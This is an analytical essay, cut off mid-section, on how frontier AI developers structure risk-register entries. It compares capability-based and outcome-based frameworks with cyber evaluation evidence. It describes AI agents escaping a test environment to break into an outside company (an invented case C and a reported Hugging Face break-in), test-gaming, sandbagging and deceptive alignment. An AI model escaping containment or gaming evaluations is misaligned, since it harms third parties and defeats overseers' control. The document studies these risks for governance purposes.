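# Choosing the unit of entry in a frontier AI risk register

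## What a risk register entry records

A risk register is an organisation's list of the risks it has identified, with what it knows and is doing about each one. Oil companies, government agencies and defence projects keep risk registers, and so can frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Each row of the list is an entry. The developer assesses each entry and accepts or rejects it as a whole, so it matters what an entry stands for. It could be a dangerous capability of the model, a harm in the outside world, a particular attacker's plan, or a property of the model such as a tendency to deceive. The kind of thing an entry stands for is the register's unit of entry.

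The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined a risk register in 2009 as a record of information about identified risks. The *Risk Register* page of the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, lists this definition alongside others from oil and gas standards that put more emphasis on use, describing a register as a tool for logging, following up and closing out risks. ISO's newer vocabulary, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines about fifty terms but not "risk register". The contents of a register therefore depend a good deal on who keeps it.

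*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the purpose of a risk register as passing information up the organisation. Teams keep a register for each important system, managers merge and rank the contents, and senior executives see a short profile of the key risks. The register is a summary, and separate records linked to it hold the detail.

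Safety engineers call a similar record a hazard log. The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its version in ASEMS's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for its equipment projects. A project opens the log at the earliest stage and keeps it current throughout the system's life. The log covers hazards, accidents, the sequences that lead from hazards to accidents, the measures against them, and the argument that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Staff may not delete a hazard. They close it, mark it as out of scope or not credible, and record why, so that an auditor can later see who decided what and when.

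### The fields of an entry

Nine fields cover most of what such records hold. The two official templates arrange them differently.

| Field | What it holds | NIST template | ASEMS hazard log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | What the risk is | A short risk scenario | The hazard, and separately the accident |
| Cause | What could bring it about | No field of its own; part of the scenario | Accident sequences running from hazard to accident |
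| Consequence | What would follow | Part of the scenario | A separate part of the log, for accidents |
| Likelihood | The chance of it happening | An estimate before any new response | Probability targets and a predicted probability |
| Severity | How bad it would be | "Impact" | A severity category for the accident |
| Mitigations | Measures that lower the risk | Type, cost and description of the response | The action to reduce risk, or the reason for taking none |
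| Evidence | Grounds for the other fields | No field of its own; a linked detail record | Cross-references to analysis reports |
| Owner | Who answers for it | One owner for each risk | One owner for each measure, none for the hazard |
| Status | Where things stand | Current condition and next steps | Open or closed, with a justification |

The difference over owners follows from the unit of entry. Under the Ministry's procedure, a hazard usually has several different kinds of measure against it, and no one person can answer for them all. For example, a contractor changes the design, a training authority changes the course, and a user follows a new procedure. NIST can name one owner because each row covers a whole scenario and the response to it.

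In the Ministry's log, a hazard's status normally stays open until someone confirms that every mitigation is complete, and reports have to separate measures already in place from those still planned. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) go further in their safety-argument templates for autonomous military systems that contain machine learning, and expect only implemented measures to end up in the log. For frontier AI, even implemented measures deserve some suspicion. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many of the safeguards are recent and some have no record of sustained use in real conditions, so a developer cannot vouch for them as an older industry can for its valves and alarms. They also want a register to show the scope and assumptions under which people identified the risks, the methods they used, and each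 change between versions.

The Ministry's procedure warns that if a project enters badly defined hazards, the strict audit trail that makes the log trustworthy also makes it very hard to reorganise. ASEMS therefore advises agreeing on a structure before anyone enters data. An AI developer that starts filling in its register before choosing a unit of entry may find it similarly hard to change.

### The chain from source to harm

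ISO defines risk very broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. Safety standards narrow this to the probability and severity of harm, the sense that fits a register of dangers. The other terms in the Bureau of Indian Standards text fall into an order:

risk source → event → consequence

A risk source is an element that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk. A hazard is a source of potential harm. Ziosi and colleagues treat hazards, such as high voltage or a pathogen, as risk sources with a built-in harmful property; poor data and unclear lines of authority are risk sources but not hazards. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances. A consequence is an outcome of an event that affects someone's objectives, and in safety work the relevant consequence is harm.

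A control is any measure that maintains or modifies risk, and a mitigation is a control that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. A mitigation can work anywhere along the chain, by removing the source, making the event less likely or limiting the consequence. Residual risk is the risk that remains afterwards. ISO notes that controls do not always have the intended effect, and that residual risk can include unidentified risk. It also notes that an event can have several causes and consequences and can be the risk source for another event. These links form something closer to a web than a single chain.

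In an example from NIST, construction work cuts a fibre-optic cable that nobody had protected with conduit, a data centre loses its connection, and a company's financial systems go down. NIST puts the whole scenario on one row. Two variants, which are not NIST's, show how recording a single link would change the row. If the row were "unprotected cable", it would describe a condition that already holds, so nobody could estimate a likelihood without choosing an accident to go with it. If the row were "financial systems unavailable", its severity would be easy to state, but its likelihood would have to cover power cuts, software faults and deliberate attacks as well as construction accidents. The natural mitigation would also change, from conduit to a backup system. NIST rates an entry's exposure by multiplying likelihood by impact, and the product means little if the two numbers refer to different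 links.

The unit of entry is the link in the chain that gets its own row in the register. Writers on AI disagree about which link that is and what to call the links. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), which proposes public documents describing an AI system and its safeguards, includes a "hazard log" whose rows are potential harms, such as severe bias or privacy violations. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) proposes a register for AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Each risk must start from an element of the system, pass through a failure mode, and end in a hazard. One example is an agent that overwhelms a database with bad or repeated queries. In this register, "hazard" means the end of the chain, which ISO would call a "consequence".

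*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) builds a safety argument around two "hazardous events", the model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while hiding other aims. By ISO's definitions neither is an event, because neither is an occurrence, and both would fit more naturally among the risk sources. This difference in terms does little damage within one document, but it becomes a serious problem when someone copies a row from one register into another and the unit changes.

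### Capability, propensity and affordance

For an AI model, the risk source is usually a capability, a propensity, an affordance or a combination of these. A capability is something the model can do when testers draw it out fully, such as finding a flaw in network software, whether or not the model tends to do it. A propensity is something the model tends to do, such as deceiving its users or resisting correction. An affordance is something the model's setting lets it do, and depends on its tools, its access and how closely people watch it. With affordances such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer, a model can do things that it cannot do in a plain chat window.

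The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells providers to look at capabilities, propensities and affordances, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It also names four risks that providers must always assess: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. This list mixes units, since cyber offence is something an attacker or a model does, while loss of control is a state the world ends up in. Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers' safety frameworks are narrower than the Code, concentrating on capabilities and propensities and giving less systematic attention to affordances. This can hide how a choice of configuration or access changes the risk.

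*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes between eliciting a system's capabilities, to identify the hazards it poses, and assessing its propensities, to judge how likely those capabilities are to cause harm. This approach suits a model that acts on its own. When a person directs the model, the likelihood of harm depends at least as much on who has access to it and what they want as on the model's propensities, and testing the model cannot determine who those people are or what they want.

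The tests are AI evaluations, in which people give a model set tasks under set conditions and score what it does. An evaluation may test whether the model can break into a practice network, whether a determined user can get past its safeguards, or whether it misleads its operators when it has a reason to. Developers rely on the results when they decide whether to add safeguards, restrict access or delay a release. The results go into the evidence field. Ziosi and colleagues stress that a capability evaluation measures what a model can do, not the risk it poses, so its results are evidence about the risk source. Estimating the likelihood of harm from them takes further steps, and Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to do this.

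Evaluations can also understate a model's capabilities when testers allow it less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. They can overstate capabilities too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions, partly because some models were trained on the test questions. Scores also vary with the choice of examples and the wording of prompts. For a safety register, understating capabilities is the more serious error, because an empty evidence field looks much like a failed attempt to elicit a capability. *The Singapore Consensus* concluded in 2025 that existing tests could not rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

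### One model, many chains

Makers of self-driving vehicles specify an operational design domain, the conditions under which they designed the system to function. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest checking a hazard analysis in two steps, first asking whether the domain is complete and then whether the analysis covers the system's functions within it. The list of hazards may be long, but the domain limits it.

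A general-purpose model has no clear boundary around its uses. The same model answers homework questions, reviews contracts, writes software and searches for security flaws, and other companies adapt it for sectors its developer has never worked in. Standards ask an organisation to start from a system's intended use. Ziosi and colleagues argue that with frontier AI the organisation must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The problem is worse because developers often assess a model early in its life, and many of the serious harms appear only after others have built it into products.

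*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) traces the difficulty to capability, generality and depth of deployment, which together may produce major risks that nobody can fully anticipate. It also treats the frontier as moving with tools, permissions and operating environments, so a model's risk can change while the model itself stays the same. For example, a register entry could become out of date because someone gave the model a browser.

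One capability can contribute to many chains of events, and many chains can end in the same harm. A register with a row for every chain would never be finished. A row for each capability keeps the list short, but the severity field then has to cover everything anyone might do with that capability. For a buried cable, the choice between the two mostly affects how tidy the register is, because there are few possible chains and an engineer can trace them.

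### Three cases

Three invented cases give the choice something to work on.

In case A, a criminal group uses a model to shut down a hospital network for ransom. The group has an ordinary paid account and little skill of its own. With the model's help, it finds a flaw in the software that staff use to log in from home, writes code to exploit it, and encrypts the patient records and the scheduling system. The hospitals turn ambulances away and postpone operations, and patients come to harm.

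In case B, a state-linked group uses the same model against a power grid. The group could already break into networks before the model existed. The model saves them time, especially in working through substation control software, which few people know well. They want to be able to cut the power when they choose, and when they do, homes, water pumps and hospitals lose electricity at the same time.

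In case C no person means any harm. The developer tests the hacking skills of a team of its own AI agents in an environment that its engineers believe is closed off from the internet. The agents get out and break into the systems of an outside company, because something there would help them do well in the test. The company's data is leaked and its service stops for a time. There is no customer to ban and no public release to delay, and the damage falls on a firm that had no part in the test. A real incident in 2026 resembles this case.

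ISO's vocabulary does not mention AI, so placing the cases on its chain is a matter of interpretation. The capability to break into computer networks is a risk source in all three. In cases A and B, people supply the intent, the relevant propensity is the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests, and the affordance is the access an account gives. In case C, the relevant propensity is to pursue a goal past the limits the engineers meant to set, and the affordances are the developer's own computers, an overlooked route to the internet and long periods with nobody watching, which outsiders seldom get. The event in each case is a break-in. The consequences fall on a hospital network in case A, a power grid in case B and a private company in case C, though the blackout in case B also affects hospitals.

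## Entries defined by a dangerous capability

When each entry in a register is a capability, one entry covers every harm that might follow from it, regardless of who directs the model or who the victims are. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a detailed public example. OpenAI does not call it a risk register, but for each tracked capability it gives a description, the feared harm, the tests used as evidence, the safeguards and a decision procedure, which is most of what an entry contains.

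### How a capability earns a row

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
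- Net new: with the tools of about 2021, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could head it off once it has begun.

Most of these criteria describe the harm, so even a capability register starts from some idea of what could go wrong. Measurability is the criterion that sets a capability register apart, because it excludes any danger that nobody yet knows how to test for. The blogger thezvi complains in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

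Three capabilities qualify as Tracked Categories in OpenAI's framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI studies five more as Research Categories but sets no thresholds for them: long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). It dropped persuasion from the framework.

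Each Tracked Category has two levels. High covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical covers those that open a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | What High triggers | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, in making a known threat | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a threat without people |
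| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without people, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

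In all three categories, reaching Critical means OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. High safeguards mostly have to be in place before release, while Critical safeguards apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

OpenAI chooses a warning score for each automated test in advance and puts the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or orders further work, such as laboratory studies and expert attacks on the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways the proposed release could lead to the harm, matches each to safeguards, and estimates the residual risk. The committee makes a recommendation, the company's leadership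 decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The Capabilities Report corresponds to a register's evidence field, and the Safeguards Report corresponds to its fields for mitigations and residual risk.

This is version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and it still appears to be in force. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the document (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI said more loosely in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. In September it was still applying the 2025 wording of the Critical cyber threshold, and it does not seem to have published a replacement by early December. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach, even as it issued a separate framework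 for regulators.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a similar unit, the critical capability level. The third version, from September 2025, defines this as a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. DeepMind identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum capability a model would need to play its part. The levels cover CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, with a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. DeepMind therefore has a row for manipulation, even though OpenAI had already removed persuasion. DeepMind defines its cyber level by added expected harm at a severe scale, which no test can measure directly. OpenAI's wording describes what the model does, which a tester can check more directly.

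### Testing the model without its safeguards

The evidence for a capability entry comes from testing the most a model can do. OpenAI tries to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the system. Testers therefore use the highest settings, the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and use tools), and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may mean training a separate "helpful-only" variant.

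A model's refusals can substantially lower its score on a capability test. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, one biology test asks for the mistake in a laboratory procedure that experts have altered so that the answer is not online. Astra scored 48% on the 156 questions, and 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Both scores exceeded the warning score of 36%, the level of a strong human expert. If the warning score had been 55%, the refusals alone would have hidden the capability.

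Tests of the safeguards are separate evidence and belong in the mitigations field. They include expert attempts to get past refusals, public rewards for jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's training to refuse), measures of how often monitors catch abuse, and attempts to open many accounts without detection. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the safeguarded model and treat the lower score as proof of safety. In version 2 it called that approach "flawed" and dropped it. A safeguarded model may fail a test because it refuses the questions, so a low score is weak evidence that the model would withstand someone who keeps trying better jailbreaks.

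For the same reason, a capability entry rarely closes. Refusal training, monitoring and account bans lower the chance of harm, but the underlying model keeps the capability. New evidence also tends to push the entry toward confirming the capability, because a successful test settles whether the model has it and a failed one does not. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because better scaffolding may draw out more later.

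A developer could close an entry by removing the capability, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or training the model to forget it. OpenAI lists both among its possible safeguards, but states that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. If another developer released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own under certain conditions, but its own model's rating would not change, so the entry would stay open. For biology, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, regardless of how many capable models have appeared since.

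The Ministry of Defence's practice of closing a hazard once someone has confirmed its mitigations transfers badly, because every serious row would stay open permanently. A more useful status field would record the model's level and the conditions under which the developer has judged the safeguards sufficient, such as public release with advanced cyber functions restricted.

### The rating of GPT-6 Astra

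OpenAI's first Critical rating shows how the procedure works in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra, a model then still in development, was not involved. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet new security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

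OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it released the model.

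The evidence for the rating comes from benchmarks and supervised attacks. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. On one task, for example, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

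In the supervised attacks, Astra targeted a widely used browser and an operating system kernel, and OpenAI's experts could step in only for safety and to check results. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections on a build that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The kernel attack took less than 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the challenges graded Hard, up from 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven graded Elite. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

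The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but one browser and one kernel are not obviously "many", and Irregular evidently meant something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI means by "hardened". The framework allows for this mismatch because the committee weighs all the evidence and need not follow any one score. Choosing the higher rating was also safer than risking one that was too low. But the rating is a judgement informed by measurements, and a register that recorded only "Critical" would omit the disagreement about it.

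OpenAI's response fits the written rules less closely. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. When Astra reached Critical, OpenAI paused some of the work, wrote the safeguards, and released the model under the 2025 framework.

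The safeguards were substantial. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions at first, and monitors could stop a task that looked unauthorised. But the framework has no Critical standard against which an outsider could check these safeguards, and a partial pause counts as "halt further development" only on a generous reading.

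The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) added evidence about the capability three months after the release. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

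Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. A setup error had given the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. Both made the test easier than a real attack on a company that monitors its network, though many organisations do not. The institute describes the results as a rapid advance since April 2026, when it reported that a model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

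### Capability as a stand-in for risk

The main objection to capability entries is that they measure what a model can do, while risk also depends on who can use it and how well its targets are defended. Two developers with identical models would have identical capability entries, even if one gave access to anyone with a payment card and the other only to a dozen vetted researchers. Thesis9 points out that the Zero Energy result does not show that someone with the public version of the model could get into a real company. Capability entries can also understate risk. OpenAI's thresholds refer to hardened targets, but a model well below them may be able to break into a hospital with old software.

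The tests are also often stand-ins for the capability. To look for Critical biological capability, OpenAI asks Astra to predict, among other things, how mutations change the behaviour of a harmless human protein. OpenAI chose the warning score after consulting 14 outside experts, and admits that setting one is difficult. It retired another biology test partly because some versions of the model had inferred from the name of a setting that each question had only one right answer. Estimating the risk of a pandemic from a score like this takes several inferences, and each adds uncertainty.

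The argument for defining entries by capability is that capability can be measured now. A developer can run the tests before anyone outside has the model, and an independent laboratory can repeat them. To estimate the probability of an attack on a power grid, the developer would need to know how many groups want to attack it, how skilled they are and how well the grid's operators would respond. For harms that have never happened, there are no past cases to count. The tests also give early warning. OpenAI began restricting work on Astra almost four weeks before release, based on test results that did not concern any particular attacker.

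How well the reply works depends on how capable the model is. In 2025 OpenAI could still write that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. When that is true, a low score is nearly enough to show that the risk is low, because a model that cannot help with an attack will not help even if its safeguards fail. Astra's safety depends on its safeguards, which the capability score does not measure. Capability entries are therefore most useful as a filter, for showing that a model does not yet need a long safety argument. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the register needs another way to state how much risk is left.

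Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged that OpenAI chose its categories before developing its threat models, whereas a risk manager would expect the analysis of threats to produce the categories. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

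The framework mostly supports this criticism, since OpenAI commits to developing a threat model "for each Tracked Category". The criticism is a little too strong, because OpenAI tracks a capability only if it has a plausible path to severe harm. Still, sketching one path to justify a category takes much less work than searching for all the paths that matter. Someone who starts a threat model from "cybersecurity" will also tend to miss threats outside it. The study graded only what companies had published, so a company's low score may partly reflect work it has kept private.

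### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to have the most mechanical version of this approach. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels, each with a fixed set of safeguards that Anthropic had to apply if a model reached the threshold. Version 3 (February 2026) replaced much of this with risk reports, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months.

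One reason was that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of its quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory study might have helped, but more capable models had come out by the time it was finished. Anthropic had already faced this problem in May 2025, when it applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI was in the same position with Astra, and a rule that requires a clear yes or no works poorly in such cases.

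Anthropic also gave a reason related more to competition than to measurement. It said that some safeguards at the higher levels, such as security against the most capable state attackers, might be beyond any company acting alone, and that governments had been slow to require them of everyone. Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

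A risk report is meant to set out a model's capabilities, the specific ways it might cause harm and the mitigations in place, and to judge the overall risk. Anthropic divides the subject into four categories: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by a misaligned model that people rely on and trust with access, and the automation of research. The two weapons categories are close to capability entries. Sabotage is different because it depends on the model's propensity and affordances.

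A risk report answers the proxy objection better than a threshold can, because it has to connect the capability to the harm and account for the safeguards. It is also easier to slant, because outsiders have to judge an argument that the company wrote about its own product, whereas with a fixed threshold they could ask whether the model had crossed it and whether the safeguards were in place. A developer could keep both and use the threshold to decide when a full report is due.

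### The three cases as capability entries

All three invented cases go into one row. The illustrative entry below uses OpenAI's categories and assumes that the model has reached High in cybersecurity. That level fits a model that can find and exploit a flaw in a hospital's login software for someone with little skill.

| Field | The cybersecurity entry |
|---|---|
| Description | The model can find and exploit useful software flaws with little human help |
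| Cause | Training; nothing about any attacker |
| Consequence | Anything a break-in can lead to, from a leaked database to a blackout |
| Likelihood | No single figure: the capability is established, and the chance of harm differs in each case |
| Severity | That of the worst credible case, here the power grid |
| Mitigations | Refusals, account monitoring, vetted access, protection of the model's weights, isolation of test environments, monitoring of agents |
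| Evidence | Cyber tests of the helpful-only model |
| Owner | Hard to settle on one, since account enforcement, model training and research security are different teams |
| Status | Open; High; safeguards judged sufficient for stated uses |

The row suits case A best. The criminals' lack of skill is the bottleneck that the High threshold describes, and refusals and account bans apply directly to them. The severity field fits less well, because an attack on one hospital network, however terrible for its patients, would probably fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The attack still belongs in the row because the same model could help hundreds of such groups at once.

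In case B the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the risk depends on how much time the model saves people who are already expert, and a benchmark that the model solves alone does not measure that. OpenAI's assessment of Astra fills some of the gap by dividing the capability into scenarios, such as the disruption of industrial control systems and other critical infrastructure. For each scenario, it evaluates whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. Case B also requires stronger mitigations, because a well-funded group can spread harmless-looking requests over many accounts or try to steal the model.

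Case C shares the capability but almost nothing else. No outside user was involved, so the 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reports for Astra would not have protected the company whose data leaked. The relevant mitigations are isolation, monitoring and training the agents to respect limits. OpenAI does recognise this path, and requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability.

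Testing for the capability is part of the danger. To get good evidence for the row, the developer runs its most capable agents with refusals removed, strong tools and a hard target, the conditions in which the agents of case C got out. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. For Astra, OpenAI used a version of the test that stays offline throughout each run.

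## Entries defined by a harm or outcome

A register can also have an entry for each harm the developer wants to prevent. The developer then works out how a model could contribute to each one. The main public example is Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026. It lists "catastrophic outcomes" in three domains: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control.

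### Working back from the outcome

Once it has its outcomes, Meta holds threat-modelling exercises, in which experts look for causal paths that might be enough to bring an outcome about. It calls each path a threat scenario. For every scenario it identifies the capabilities, and sometimes the propensities, that a model would need in order to help, and it tests the model for them. In cybersecurity the result looks like this:

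| Outcome | Threat scenario | Examples of enabling capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1: a much cheaper or easier cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | The model helps to compromise an environment with security typical of its kind, for example to hold it to ransom, for much less money or time than without frontier AI | Running whole intrusions undetected; targeted phishing at scale; malware that evades detection; mapping networks faster than a professional |
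| Cyber 2: automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software, with the same losses | The model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more, for much less money or time | Reliably finding and exploiting flaws in complex real code |
| Cyber 3: the same losses through large-scale fraud, extortion and scams | The model automates the steps of a scam, from choosing victims to moving the money | Moving funds past anti-laundering controls; running tens of thousands of realistic accounts |

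Meta's three cybersecurity rows describe the same harm, but the means is a break-in in one, an unknown flaw in another and a scam in the third. Cyber 2 is close to a capability entry with a harm clause attached, and OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers much the same ability. If Meta had defined its rows by harm alone, it would have had one row for all of cybersecurity, which would have been too broad to test.

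Thresholds in biology also combine the two units. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, finds in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that most published thresholds depend, with slight variations, on whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use biological threats.

Entries defined by an outcome differ from those defined by a capability mainly in the order of work. For Cyber 3, Meta studies how fraud operates now, looks for the largest bottlenecks scammers face, and then designs tests of whether a model could remove them. A developer that starts from "cybersecurity" as a capability has no particular reason to look at scams.

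### The evidence for Cyber 1

Meta gathers the evidence in two rounds. The first is a suite of "simple" capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a weakness to find a hidden string of text. Each has one target, minimal defences and a few steps. Meta scores the model by pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and can stop testing. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and holds back that deployment until it finishes the second round.

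A model can reach a pass@10 of 75% on a single challenge by succeeding on just 13% of its attempts, because the chance of ten failures in a row is then 0.87^10, or about 25%. This calculation is not in Meta's document. A low bar makes sense in a first filter, which is meant to show that a risk is absent, because a false alarm only leads to more testing.

In the second round, the model attacks a network of several machines with standard defences. It has to get in, gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine and reach its objective. Meta says it will rate a model "high" for "reliable and consistent success" on such challenges, but its example requires less: completing one corporate-scale challenge end to end, under pass@10 scoring, without triggering an alert. The equivalent for Cyber 2 is working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

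Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers a model released that July. The model succeeded on 92.9% of single attempts at Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, up from 65.4% for its predecessor. Its scores on the hardest suites were much lower, at 0.8% on ExploitGym and 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, which consists of complete attack scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 14.8% and 26.0% on the same suites. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar gap in Muse Spark, which handled well-known techniques one at a time but did not consistently combine them into longer operations.

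Meta nevertheless concluded that it could not rule out "high" before mitigation. That is defensible, because a success rate per attempt does not show whether the model meets a rule based on ten attempts at one challenge. But Meta describes the finding inconsistently, saying in one passage that the unmitigated model "demonstrated" capabilities at the high level and in others only that it cannot rule them out. The safeguards are the same either way, but a status field should record whether the capabilities were demonstrated or could not be ruled out.

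### What a rating sets off

A model is "high" if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario, meaning it would be a material factor. It is "critical" if continued development could do so, or if deployment would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned setting. For a "high" model, Meta must tighten access to the weights and validate mitigations that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before deploying it. For a "critical" model, Meta must do this before continuing development.

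One scenario is enough to make a model's overall rating "high", so a model that can get through one corporate network unnoticed is "high" even if it is useless to scammers and knows little biology. This is a cautious rule for deciding on a release, but the overall rating is a poor summary because it doesn't show which scenario led to it or which safeguard is missing. In the Muse Spark report, Meta rates each domain separately and, in biology and chemistry, names the outcomes behind the rating. A register could do the same by keeping a row for each outcome and taking the model's rating from the worst row.

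The first version of the framework, from February 2025, set a higher bar, since a model had to "uniquely enable" a scenario to reach a threshold. The response was "Do not release" at the high threshold and "Stop" at the critical one. Meta changed these to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with mitigations". More models will now reach a threshold, but reaching one no longer blocks their release or development.

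The rating also depends on the form of deployment. For internal use, Meta tests the base model. For access through an API, which lets outside developers build on the model, it adds tools and scaffolding. If it plans to publish the weights, it also fine-tunes the model, as an attacker could. Two developers with identical models can therefore have different ratings, which partly addresses the complaint that capability entries ignore who has access.

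### How stable outcomes are

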